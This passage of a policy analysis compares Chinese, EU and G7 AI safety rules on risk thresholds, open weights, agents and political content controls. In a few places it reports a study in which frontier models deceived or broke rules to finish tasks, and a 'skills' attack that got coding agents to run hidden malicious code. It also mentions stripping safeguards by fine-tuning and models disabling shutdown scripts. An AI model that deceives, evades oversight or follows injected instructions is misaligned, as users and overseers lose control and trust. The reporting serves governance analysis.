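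The signatory then applies acceptance criteria to decide whether each risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level, so that the signatory knows in advance what would count as more dangerous. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of the model's capabilities, users may find ways to improve it after release, and attackers may get around its safeguards. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must act on it, and can add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict access, or keep the model off the market. The same rule applies during development, so a dangerous result can interrupt a project long before launch.

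Signatories largely choose their own safeguards. The Code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. A separate commitment covers protecting the model from theft, including by employees.

The signatory then explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that its conclusion depends on nobody outside the company having the weights. If the weights leaked, the company would have to reconsider, and the AI Office would know why. This is more useful than a list of passed tests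 because a reader can see which assumption the decision depends on.

A signatory can still choose a tier that allows too much risk. The procedure lets a regulator see that choice but doesn't specify the right threshold, and for most of these risks there is no scientific consensus on what the threshold should be.

### Tests without a threshold in the Hiroshima Code

The Hiroshima Code asks organisations, in the first of its eleven actions, to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life. They should combine internal and independent external testing, using methods such as red-teaming, and test in secure environments at several points, especially before release. They should also record their datasets, processes and decisions so that people can later trace how a problem arose. The second action is to keep looking for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and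 the Code suggests rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

These measures are meant to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the Hiroshima Code does not define "unreasonable". Its introduction to the actions describes some conduct as unacceptable, including developing or deploying systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. But it sets no test score, level of harm or amount of computing power at which an organisation must hold a system back. If two companies found the same weakness in similar models, one could release its model while the other waited, and both could truthfully report that they had tested for risks and taken appropriate measures.

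The Hiroshima Code was probably much easier to agree on in 2023 without a common threshold, because the G7 members regulate AI in different ways. The Code acknowledges that each jurisdiction may take its own approach. The omission also lets a company describe its existing procedure instead of having to reconcile a common threshold with the tiers it sets under the EU Code. However, it also means that the Hiroshima Code adds almost nothing to the release decision of a developer that already tests its models.

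### One open-weight agent model under all three texts

Suppose a developer outside the EU is training an agent model that writes software and operates computers. Training takes 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, four times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer has signed the EU Code, reports under the Hiroshima Code and follows the TC260 framework. It wants to offer the agent as an online service in China and the EU and to publish the weights on the same day. The test results below are also hypothetical.

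Under the AI Act, the developer first has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass the computing-power threshold, which may be before training starts. Computing power does not trigger any duty under the other two texts. Under the TC260 framework, the developer should consider where customers will use the agent, how independently it will act and how many people it will reach.

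The developer can keep a single register of risks. Entries on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control are useful for all three texts, although each text needs some additional entries. The register has to cover harmful manipulation of large groups for the EU Code, and output content and effects on jobs, among other things, for the TC260 framework.

The cyber tests are also reusable. In an isolated network, the testers have the agent attempt 20 simulated multi-step attacks on company systems. They test the agent with its safeguards in place, then test a copy fine-tuned until it no longer refuses anything, as an attacker could do with published weights. The agent with safeguards completes one attack, and the fine-tuned copy completes nine.

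The developer's framework under the EU Code sets the unacceptable tier at six completed attacks and adds a safety margin of two, so any model that completes four or more fails. The online service passes because customers can use only the version with safeguards, and the developer can close the accounts of anyone who misuses it. Publishing the weights fails because anyone who downloads them can make the copy without safeguards, which completed nine attacks. The developer removes attack code and hacking guides from the training data and retrains part of the model. The copy without safeguards now completes five attacks. That is below the unacceptable tier but within the safety margin, so the developer launches the online service and withholds the weights.

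The TC260 framework would not lead to this result so directly. The grade should be low if a small company uses the agent to schedule meetings, and much higher if a power company lets it maintain control software. Published weights have no fixed scenario or scale, because the people who download them decide on both later. The developer could assume the most dangerous plausible use, which would make nearly every capable open model high-risk. It could also leave the grading to each company that deploys the model, but then nobody would grade the release of the weights. A formal grading standard would be more useful to open-weight developers if TC260 chose between these options.

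In its Hiroshima report, the developer can describe the same tests, the retraining and its reasons for withholding the weights. It would still have met the Hiroshima Code's general request for testing and mitigation if it had published the weights, as long as it considered the risk reasonable.

| Piece of work | TC260 framework | EU Code | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of risks | Usable, with additions on content and social effects | Usable, with all four compulsory risks | Usable |
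| Attack tests with and without safeguards | Help to show how capable the agent is | Compared with the developer's own tiers | Evidence of testing before release |
| Records of training data | Show where the data came from | Support the account of safeguards | Support traceability |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Measures matched to the grade of the use | Tier and safety margin set in advance | "Unreasonable" risk, left undefined |
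| Explanation of the decision | Safeguards suited to each use | Justification in the model report | Public description of tests and policies |

The developer therefore does most of the technical work once but writes separate reasons for its decision for each text. Some other work is useful in only one jurisdiction. The provider of an online service for the Chinese public has to file it with Chinese regulators, and a non-EU provider generally needs an authorised representative in the EU.

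Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that wants to publish its weights for China only can clearly exclude the EU market, for instance in its licence. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the responsible provider. This shifts the legal duty to that company but does little to reduce the danger, because a criminal in Europe can download the file from a Chinese platform and ignore the licence. A developer can make a separate release decision for each jurisdiction if it hosts the model, but publishing the weights is in effect one decision for the whole world. The strictest text governs that decision only if the developer wants access to the market where the text applies.

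### When anyone can remove the safeguards

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, argues that developers should release a model openly only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks effectively. It proposes several degrees of openness, to be chosen based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Of the three texts, the EU Code comes closest to this position, although it doesn't treat open release as inherently suspect.

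The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. Signatories of the Code must consider how they plan to release a model and whether attackers could remove its safeguards, which must be sufficiently robust against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning. A signatory can begin with limited access and publish the weights later. In practice, an assessment of published weights should give little credit to a refusal that disappears after a few hours of fine-tuning and more to a safeguard in the training data, which fits the research on filtering that Tse and colleagues cite.

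The EU duties weaken considerably once a model's weights are published. The Code's security commitment is meant to prevent theft of the model, so it ends at that point. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. People who modify a published model mostly escape the rules too, because under the Commission's guidelines they normally count as providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

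TC260 has been slower to move from describing this problem to proposing a remedy. Sheehan and Singer report that it warned in version 2.0 that open-source foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its only technical countermeasure for this risk was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models to products built on them. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. It would help a company that unknowingly builds on a flawed model, but it would not stop a criminal who wants a model without safeguards.

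Version 3.0 also addresses the people who use open models. In the transcript that 华侨网 reposted, Wen's interviewer says the framework now identifies prohibited acts in downloading and using these models. Such prohibitions can guide companies and universities, and platforms could write them into their terms of use. They have little effect on someone who already intends to commit a crime. The EU Code puts the burden on the developer before release, when it can still withhold the weights.

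The G7 has no separate rule for open weights. It asks organisations to secure model weights against cyberattacks and insider threats, which makes sense for a company that keeps them private. A developer that intends to publish its weights has to rely on the Code's general actions on testing and mitigation.

None of the texts can require a technical fix that doesn't yet work reliably. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, calls tamper-resistant architectures and machine unlearning promising. Critics say these methods weaken useful abilities or are too easy to circumvent. CFG thinks it is far too early to dismiss them and wants developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and OpenAI to invest more in them. But a developer deciding on a release today can't rely on methods that may mature later.

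The choice also depends on how a government values open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes that officials in Beijing found the danger tolerable when developers published the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. It says China has benefited from open models because DeepSeek's release showed that the country was less far behind than many had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models brought Chinese technology into workflows around the world. A government that weighs these benefits may tolerate more risk than a company would under the risk tiers it defines for the EU Code.

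Beijing's tolerance may have limits, however. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Such a ban would be stricter than anything in the TC260 framework, and it would come from trade officials rather than follow from a risk grade. CNAS also warns that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably. If a threshold is badly set, an open model that it wrongly clears spreads worldwide, whether the threshold is for a ministry's ban or a company's risk tier.

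### Rules for agents

Agents make it harder to decide who should act, because the danger depends on both the model and the tools someone connects to it. Of the three texts, the TC260 framework gives agents the most space. The second appendix of version 3.0 is a separate framework for managing the risks of agents, and at nine pages in Chinese it is the longest of the three appendices. Version 3.0 also has new entries on agents' permissions, planning, tools and memory, and most of these entries concern the finished product.

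In a report from earlier in the year, TC260 identified 11 threats across four abilities of an agent (perception, planning, memory and action) and proposed measures for each. According to AI Safety in China, most of the threats are near-term and operational, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The measures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

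OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, attracted so much attention in early 2026 that several Chinese agencies issued warnings. Issue 26 of *AI Safety in China* also reports new standards and safety assessments for the cloud platforms where people run the agent. Targeting these platforms is sensible because a regulator can reach a handful of cloud companies much more easily than every user of an agent.

The EU Code has no separate chapter on agents. It covers them through duties on the underlying model. A signatory has to consider the model's abilities, such as long-term planning and tool use, its access to other systems, and the degree of human oversight. Tests should reflect the software that people will foreseeably build around the model. The Code also mentions ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying the model behind an agent and providing tools to monitor incidents. But a small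 company that builds a booking agent on someone else's model is normally not a provider under this part of the Act. If the company gives the agent a customer's bank password and too much freedom, the Code's duties don't apply to the company, but the TC260 framework does cover that kind of mistake.

Recent Chinese research, also summarised by AI Safety in China, supports action at both levels. Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in dilemmas where an agent could complete its task only by acting maliciously. Eight misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the rate, but it shifted the behaviour from strategic deception to openly breaking rules and justifying it. The scenarios were extreme by design, so the rate is little evidence of how often models misbehave in everyday use. Still, a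 deployer can hardly train this tendency out of a model, and the developer is better placed to do so.

SkillJect tested attacks on coding agents through add-on packages called "skills." It hid malicious code in the packages' helper scripts and used innocent-looking instructions to get the agent to run it. The attack succeeded in 95 percent of attempts across four models, compared with 11 percent for direct malicious instructions. A test of the model alone would have missed most of this danger, and safety filters that look only for suspicious instructions tend to miss the attack. TC260's advice to check third-party tools applies here if the check compares a skill's documentation with what its code does.

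The 2023 Hiroshima Code doesn't mention agents, but version 2.0 of its reporting questionnaire includes questions about them. In *Governing agentic AI*, a December post on the OECD's policy blog, Russo and Choi (2026) analysed the first answers. Of 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, for purposes including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they address agents when managing risks over a system's life.

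Only eight of the 26 organisations describe assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other software. One is a micro-enterprise that examines which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action", so such an assessment evidently doesn't require a large safety department. Some of the other 18 may do similar work without mentioning it, since the figures cover only what organisations chose to describe.

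The low number matters because the other two texts both call for this assessment, though in different ways. For the hypothetical developer above, it would mean testing the agent with the tools that customers will connect and telling them which permissions the tests covered. Under TC260's approach, a power company that granted the agent wider access would need to repeat the assessment. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to consider such access beforehand if that access was reasonably foreseeable. Both companies could use the Hiroshima questionnaire to describe what they had done, but it would give them no reason to refuse the access.

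## Control of content: political speech, disinformation and manipulation

A Chinese national standard that TC260 administers sets pass marks for what a model says about politics. The TC260 framework, however, sets no test score at which a developer must hold back a model that can carry out cyberattacks. The G7 and the EU also treat disinformation and manipulation as dangers, but their texts don't specify which political views a model may express.

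### From a listed risk to a legal duty

In China, "information content risk" means the risk that AI produces or spreads illegal, false or politically unacceptable content. The term could cover both a chatbot that invents a drug dose and one that mocks a Party leader. TC260 put this risk first among the application risks in version 1.0 of its framework.

In version 3.0, the class of application risks begins with agents, robots and cyberattacks instead. Content also appears among the inherent risks, where TC260 warns that false or biased training data can disturb the alignment of a model's values and even lead it to produce illegal information. The framework therefore treats unsuitable training documents as a technical weakness of the model, in the same class as a backdoor.

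The framework is not binding, but the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are. Providers must uphold "socialist core values". Their services must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance through further training) and report to the authorities. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory that only uses its model internally.

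The measures are still the legal basis for the filing of AI services, as the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) confirms. Newer content duties have come in separate rules:

- **Minors:** since 1 March 2026, providers of generative AI have needed safety systems that keep harmful material away from children, according to Mondaq's *The CAC introduces new online safety rules for the protection of minors*.
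- **Human-like services:** since 15 July 2026, providers of AI companions and similar products have had to follow rules issued by five government bodies. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists the banned conduct, which includes generating subversive content, encouraging self-harm, fostering emotional dependence and manipulating users into unreasonable decisions.

The rules on human-like services have a narrower scope than the 2023 measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules also go beyond politics by addressing dependence. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that human-like services raise problems well outside traditional content moderation.

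The political duties remain, though. In July 2026 the CAC invited comments on a revised draft of its general rules for internet information services. The draft requires both providers and regulators to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and be guided by socialist core values.

### The pass marks in the national standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, sets out what counts as a breach of socialist core values. Developers need this detail to test their models. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that helped draft it.

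The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern socialist core values and nearly repeat the list in the 2023 measures. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as the disclosure of trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for services such as medical or financial information. The standard calls the first 29 "illegal and unhealthy" information.

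| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy information |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
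| The model's answers, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The main question bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Developers must update all the banks at least once a month. They also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks related to core values and 100 for each type of discrimination.

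The limit on data sources can remove far more than the offending text. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news archive and decides that 60 of them, or 6 percent, harm China's national image. It then can't use any of the archive, including the other 940 pages. The result depends heavily on how the developer interprets "national image", and a cautious company has good reason to interpret it broadly.

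Under the two refusal tests, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 clearly unacceptable questions but no more than 15 of 300 questions that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, among other subjects. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese politics at all would therefore fail. The safest way to pass is to answer such questions in line with the official position, so the standard probably encourages slanted answers as well as refusals.

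The standard covers the model itself as well as the filters around it. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, and providers are to treat the safety of that output as a main measure of quality during training. The standard suggests fine-tuning on specially labelled examples. Providers must also screen what users type, and announce that they will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited content. On phones and other devices that run a model locally, the output must be checked against a keyword library.

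The standard is formally a recommendation, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates, but it has practical force because it supports the filing procedure. CSET, the US research centre that translated it, finds it unclear how far authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release new models.

### Democratic values and harmful manipulation

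The Hiroshima Code also contains political values. It asks organisations to respect human rights, the rule of law and democracy when they design and deploy AI. But the G7 doesn't define disinformation or set a limit on it, so each organisation decides what to test.

The wording protects democracy as a system, including people's freedom to criticise a government, while the Chinese list protects the state and its image from such criticism. Both texts could lead a developer to block a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, but they would lead to different results if the video were genuine.

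The EU Code's category of harmful manipulation is narrower. It covers persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect are particular concerns. The category depends on what the model can do and to how many people, and does not list forbidden opinions.

Some companies outside China have adopted the same idea in their policies. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it had added harmful manipulation to its risk domains (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The Shanghai framework, which also has a red line for large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, is closer to this approach than to the national standard. Chinese experts are therefore familiar with manipulation as a dangerous capability, but the binding tests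 concern individual outputs.

Apart from the Code, the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions and cause significant harm, and it requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties also apply to AI systems and their users, while the Code's safety chapter deals with the largest models.

### Five outputs and a refusal

The table applies the wording of the texts to six invented cases.

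| Output | Chinese rules | Hiroshima Code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 | Failure, as harm to the national image or social stability | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A refusal to discuss those killings | Expected | At odds with its human rights language | Not manipulation, but possibly a risk to freedom of expression |
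| A single fake photograph of a flood | Failure, as false and harmful information | Possibly disinformation | Normally too small to matter |
| Personalised messages that mislead millions of voters | Failure | Failure | The central case of harmful manipulation |
| An insult about someone's home region | Failure, as discrimination | Possibly harm to an individual | Normally too small to matter |
| A companion that makes a lonely user dependent on it | Failure under the 2026 rules | Not mentioned | Normally too small, though mental health is on the wider list of risks |

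The two rows on the 1989 killings conflict most clearly. A Chinese provider whose chatbot accurately answers a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square risks breaking the 2023 measures, and the question is an obvious candidate for the provider's refusal bank. Refusing to answer it would lower the model's score in an American test of political censorship.

The consequence under the EU Code is less direct. One refused history question is not a systemic risk, but METR's sample framework for companies that sign the Code lists freedom of expression and information among the areas a developer should check for risks. If a model with tens of millions of European users systematically withheld information about a foreign government's crimes, its developer would have reason to consider the effect on public debate, though the Code would not require it to conclude that the risk is unacceptable.

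The texts largely agree on the harm of a fake picture of a flood, but they differ on the level at which to act. A Chinese provider has to prevent the individual picture. An EU signatory assesses whether its model makes deception possible on a scale that matters for the whole EU market, and leaves individual pictures to labelling rules, platforms and ordinary law.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

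Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, links DeepSeek's avoidance of political topics directly to the 2023 measures. Several measurements suggest that Chinese models differ from others in how they handle such topics, though estimates of the size of the difference vary.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) compares how four Chinese models and five from elsewhere answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

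Censored training data could explain part of this, since a model trained on it has less information about Liu. But Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models also censored more than the other models in English, where far more uncensored text is available. This suggests that developers chose to censor some answers, in addition to any gaps in the data. The comparison included older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

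The testing firm Promptfoo reported a much higher figure in January 2025. It tested DeepSeek R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85 percent. Both the 36 and 85 percent figures can be correct, because the rate depends on the questions. Promptfoo's prompts covered topics it expected DeepSeek to censor, and a set with more questions about, say, economic policy would produce a lower rate. Comparing several models on the same questions is more informative than any single percentage.

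Refusal rates also don't capture answers that are fluent but misleading. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many narratives that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading and associated with the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, and its experts chose which narratives to count. The ratio is still useful because CAISI asked the American models the same questions and marked their answers the same way.

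CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so a filter on a Chinese website can't explain the result. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues studied the censorship built into DeepSeek R1 itself, using prompts that R1 censored but other models answered. They also investigated whether the censorship passes to smaller models trained on R1's output. Because they chose only prompts that R1 censored, the collection can't show how often R1 refuses political questions in general.

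The behaviour can therefore persist when someone abroad runs the open weights, as one would expect from a standard under which providers should make the model's direct output acceptable. Further training can remove it. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 trained further to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. Other foreign companies with engineers and a budget can do the same, but a school that downloads the original model probably won't.

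Censorship can also vary by language. CAISI later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. *Red Lines*, an analysis for CNAS (Remler, 2026), claims that the models' ideological alignment with the Party deepens with every release. CAISI's finding complicates that claim. A developer that earns much of its income abroad has a commercial reason to loosen restrictions for foreign users while keeping them for people who write in Chinese. A fair test of the trend would ask successive versions of one model the same questions in several languages.

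### Protecting the public or protecting the Party

The Chinese case for content safety starts from harms that people in other countries also recognise. *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (Xin and Wang, 2026) describes deepfakes as a danger to the information people rely on, to public perceptions and to individual rights. A cloned voice can trick a pensioner out of her savings, and a false picture of a collapsed bridge can send ambulances to the wrong place. A provider with millions of users can spread such material faster than the police can react, which is a reason to act before publication.

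Supporters also extend the argument from individuals to society. A researcher interviewed by China Daily (2025) about version 2.0 described the aim as defending national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. On this view, a chatbot that inflames ethnic conflict is unsafe in much the same sense as one that explains how to make a weapon. Chen Liang, a law scholar quoted by Xinhua, adds a commercial argument for the rules on human-like services, which Chen expects to push companies away from maximum immersion and user loyalty towards healthier products.

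Critics object that the rules combine these aims with protecting those in power. Business Standard reports that the government's main worries include fake disaster images and damage to senior leaders' reputations. A fake image of a flood can hurt people in the flood's path, while an unflattering but true account of a leader hurts mainly the leader. The 2023 measures have no exception for content that is true or in the public interest.

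CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a related draft standard, defines safety to include preventing physical harm and disinformation, but also censoring material that criticises Party rule or makes China look bad. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes an earlier TC260 document as instructions for a "clean" dataset with all sensitive political content removed.

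Remler goes further and calls the whole Chinese governance framework "an instrument of political control" rather than safety in the Western sense. This is convincing for the eight risks on core values, but it doesn't fit the passages in the TC260 framework on models that disable a shutdown script or help terrorists obtain weapons. A government can care about both political control and safety. Most of the 31 risks in the national standard, such as sex discrimination and defamation, would be familiar to a European lawyer.

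Defenders of the Chinese rules can also point out that the EU regulates online content. Germany and several other member states punish Holocaust denial. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, and in 2022 the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, a Renmin University report by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the EU's approach to AI as strong regulation and China's as a middle path between the EU and the United States. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* argues that regulators in the EU, Britain and China seem to want similar things, including good input data and limits on harmful AI-generated content.

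No major jurisdiction leaves online speech completely unregulated. The ban on RT is the most difficult example for the EU, because governments chose to silence particular media outlets. But RT's French branch challenged the ban in an EU court, which upheld it and published its reasons. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must normally tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal. EU law also has no general offence of harming the national image, and newspapers can report on the RT case and call the ban a mistake.

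When a model refuses a Chinese user's question, the user usually doesn't learn which rule it applied. Much of the censorship happens earlier, when developers drop data sources or label examples for fine-tuning, and nobody can appeal against those decisions. The EU and China are most similar on fraud, deepfakes and the protection of children. Their similar wording about harmful content hides their opposite aims on criticism of the government.

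### Whether content control crowds out other safety work

Some analysts also criticize Chinese companies for devoting so much effort to content that little remains for catastrophic risk. There is good evidence of different priorities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that the laboratories gave comparatively little attention to weapons misuse and almost none to loss of control. Developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already considered burdensome.

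The national standard lists 31 risks but doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about nerve gas might fall under terrorism or danger to another person's health, but the developer doesn't have to include one. At least 400 questions must cover core values. TC260 knew about the gap, since it had mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version and then removed the reference. It could add a thirty-second risk fairly easily through an existing procedure.

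Enforcement has followed the same pattern. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The totals don't separate political content from fraud or pornography, but they do indicate where inspectors spend their time, and compliance departments with limited budgets will set their priorities accordingly.

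However, a low priority for catastrophic risk doesn't prove that content work took resources from safety work. Without content rules, a company might have spent the money on a faster model. Several of Graylin's contacts instead argued that US export controls leave laboratories with too little computing power for testing. This explanation suits companies that want the controls lifted, but it is plausible. Mistral and xAI also failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index without having to meet China's political tests, so commercial pressure alone can produce weak safety work.

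Some content-control work is also useful for addressing catastrophic risks. A team that can filter forbidden political content out of training data can use similar tools to remove instructions for growing pathogens. Developers can also redirect red-teamers, classifiers and monitoring staff from one subject to another. Triolo describes a growing network of specialised Chinese safety and evaluation institutions, and Graylin, in the same collection, notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some of them.

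But the methods transfer only in part. A model that answers 15 of 300 forbidden political questions passes the refusal test, and the harm from those answers is limited. The same rate would be far too high for questions about releasing a pathogen, because one good answer could be enough for someone able to use it. Refusal tests also don't measure what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards. A developer can work on detailed tests for political content and still release models that are easy to misuse. DeepSeek helped draft a standard containing such tests, yet Remler cites a finding that agents built on its models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

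The strongest evidence would come from inside the companies, such as how many testers and how much computing power a laboratory assigned to each subject before and after the standard took effect. No Chinese developer has published such figures. On present evidence, content control clearly comes first in China's binding rules and routine enforcement, and it probably takes some staff time from other tests, but it has not been shown to be the main reason for weak work on catastrophic risk. TC260 could reduce the imbalance without relaxing any political rule by adding tests of dangerous capabilities to a standard that companies already use.

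## Who checks developers: regulators, filings and public reports

Chinese companies run the content tests in the national standard because they need the results to file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which they must do before opening it to the public. In the EU, a developer can put a new model on the market without approval, but the AI Office can later demand documents, test the model and require its withdrawal. Under the Hiroshima Code, organisations describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes the descriptions without checking whether they are true.

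### Filing a service before launch in China

An AI company in China may face two filing procedures, the older of which is for algorithms. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to rank or recommend content, in a news feed or short-video app for example, have had to file them if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Since January 2023 the same has applied to deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for technology that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) notes that companies that supply the technology must file, as well as those that offer the service. Services covered by these filing rules also need a security assessment, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

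The newer procedure covers generative AI services and is based on the Interim Measures of 2023. It uses the same criterion of influence on public opinion, which a chatbot open to everyone will usually meet. The provider first assesses its service against the national standard, using its own staff or an outside firm. It then applies to the local cyberspace office, submitting the assessment and supporting material such as its test questions and keyword list. Local officials review the file and can try out the model before the case goes to the CAC in Beijing, which publishes the names of the services that complete the procedure.

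A company that builds on a model already on the list, such as a travel agency connecting its booking assistant to one, only has to register the application locally. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed a national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them during that year, and that 435 applications or functions had been registered. Another 48 services completed the filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

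In practice, filing requires the provider to wait for a result, not just notify the regulator. In February 2026, Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average wait to two months by guiding applicants one by one (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By then, the city had completed filings for 216 large models, more than any other place in China. Officials who coach applicants presumably want them to pass, so the procedure serves industrial policy as well as control.

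Foreign brands have to file too. Apple's and Samsung's AI services for phones were among seven whose filings the CAC announced on 15 July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. The enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 targeted failure to file models, among other abuses. In its first phase, the authorities also acted against more than 26,000 accounts and nine open-source datasets. Huawei responded by checking that a generative AI service has a filing before allowing it into its app store. Such checks may matter more than inspections, because an app that isn't in the store loses most of its customers at once.

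The Interim Measures apply only to public services, so a laboratory could use a powerful new model for months to write its code and run its experiments, and it would have nothing to file under these rules until it opened the model to the public.

### How TC260 guidance becomes a yardstick

TC260's guidance gains force in stages. The committee describes a risk in its framework, plans standards to deal with it, and drafts them with companies and state institutes. A regulator can then use the finished standards to judge a product.

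The standard used in filings started as a TC260 technical document in early 2024, before the first version of the framework. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it as a national standard on 25 April 2025. In July 2026, a research centre led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so a second ministry now appears to be using it.

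Most of the framework's newer concerns are at a much earlier stage. In April 2026, AI Safety in China noted that TC260 had not updated its plan of AI safety standards since January 2025, so the plan still reflected version 1.0 of the framework. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a new working group, WG9, which is supposed to propose a structured system of standards. Until then, a special group for emerging technologies had handled most AI safety standards alongside subjects such as quantum computing.

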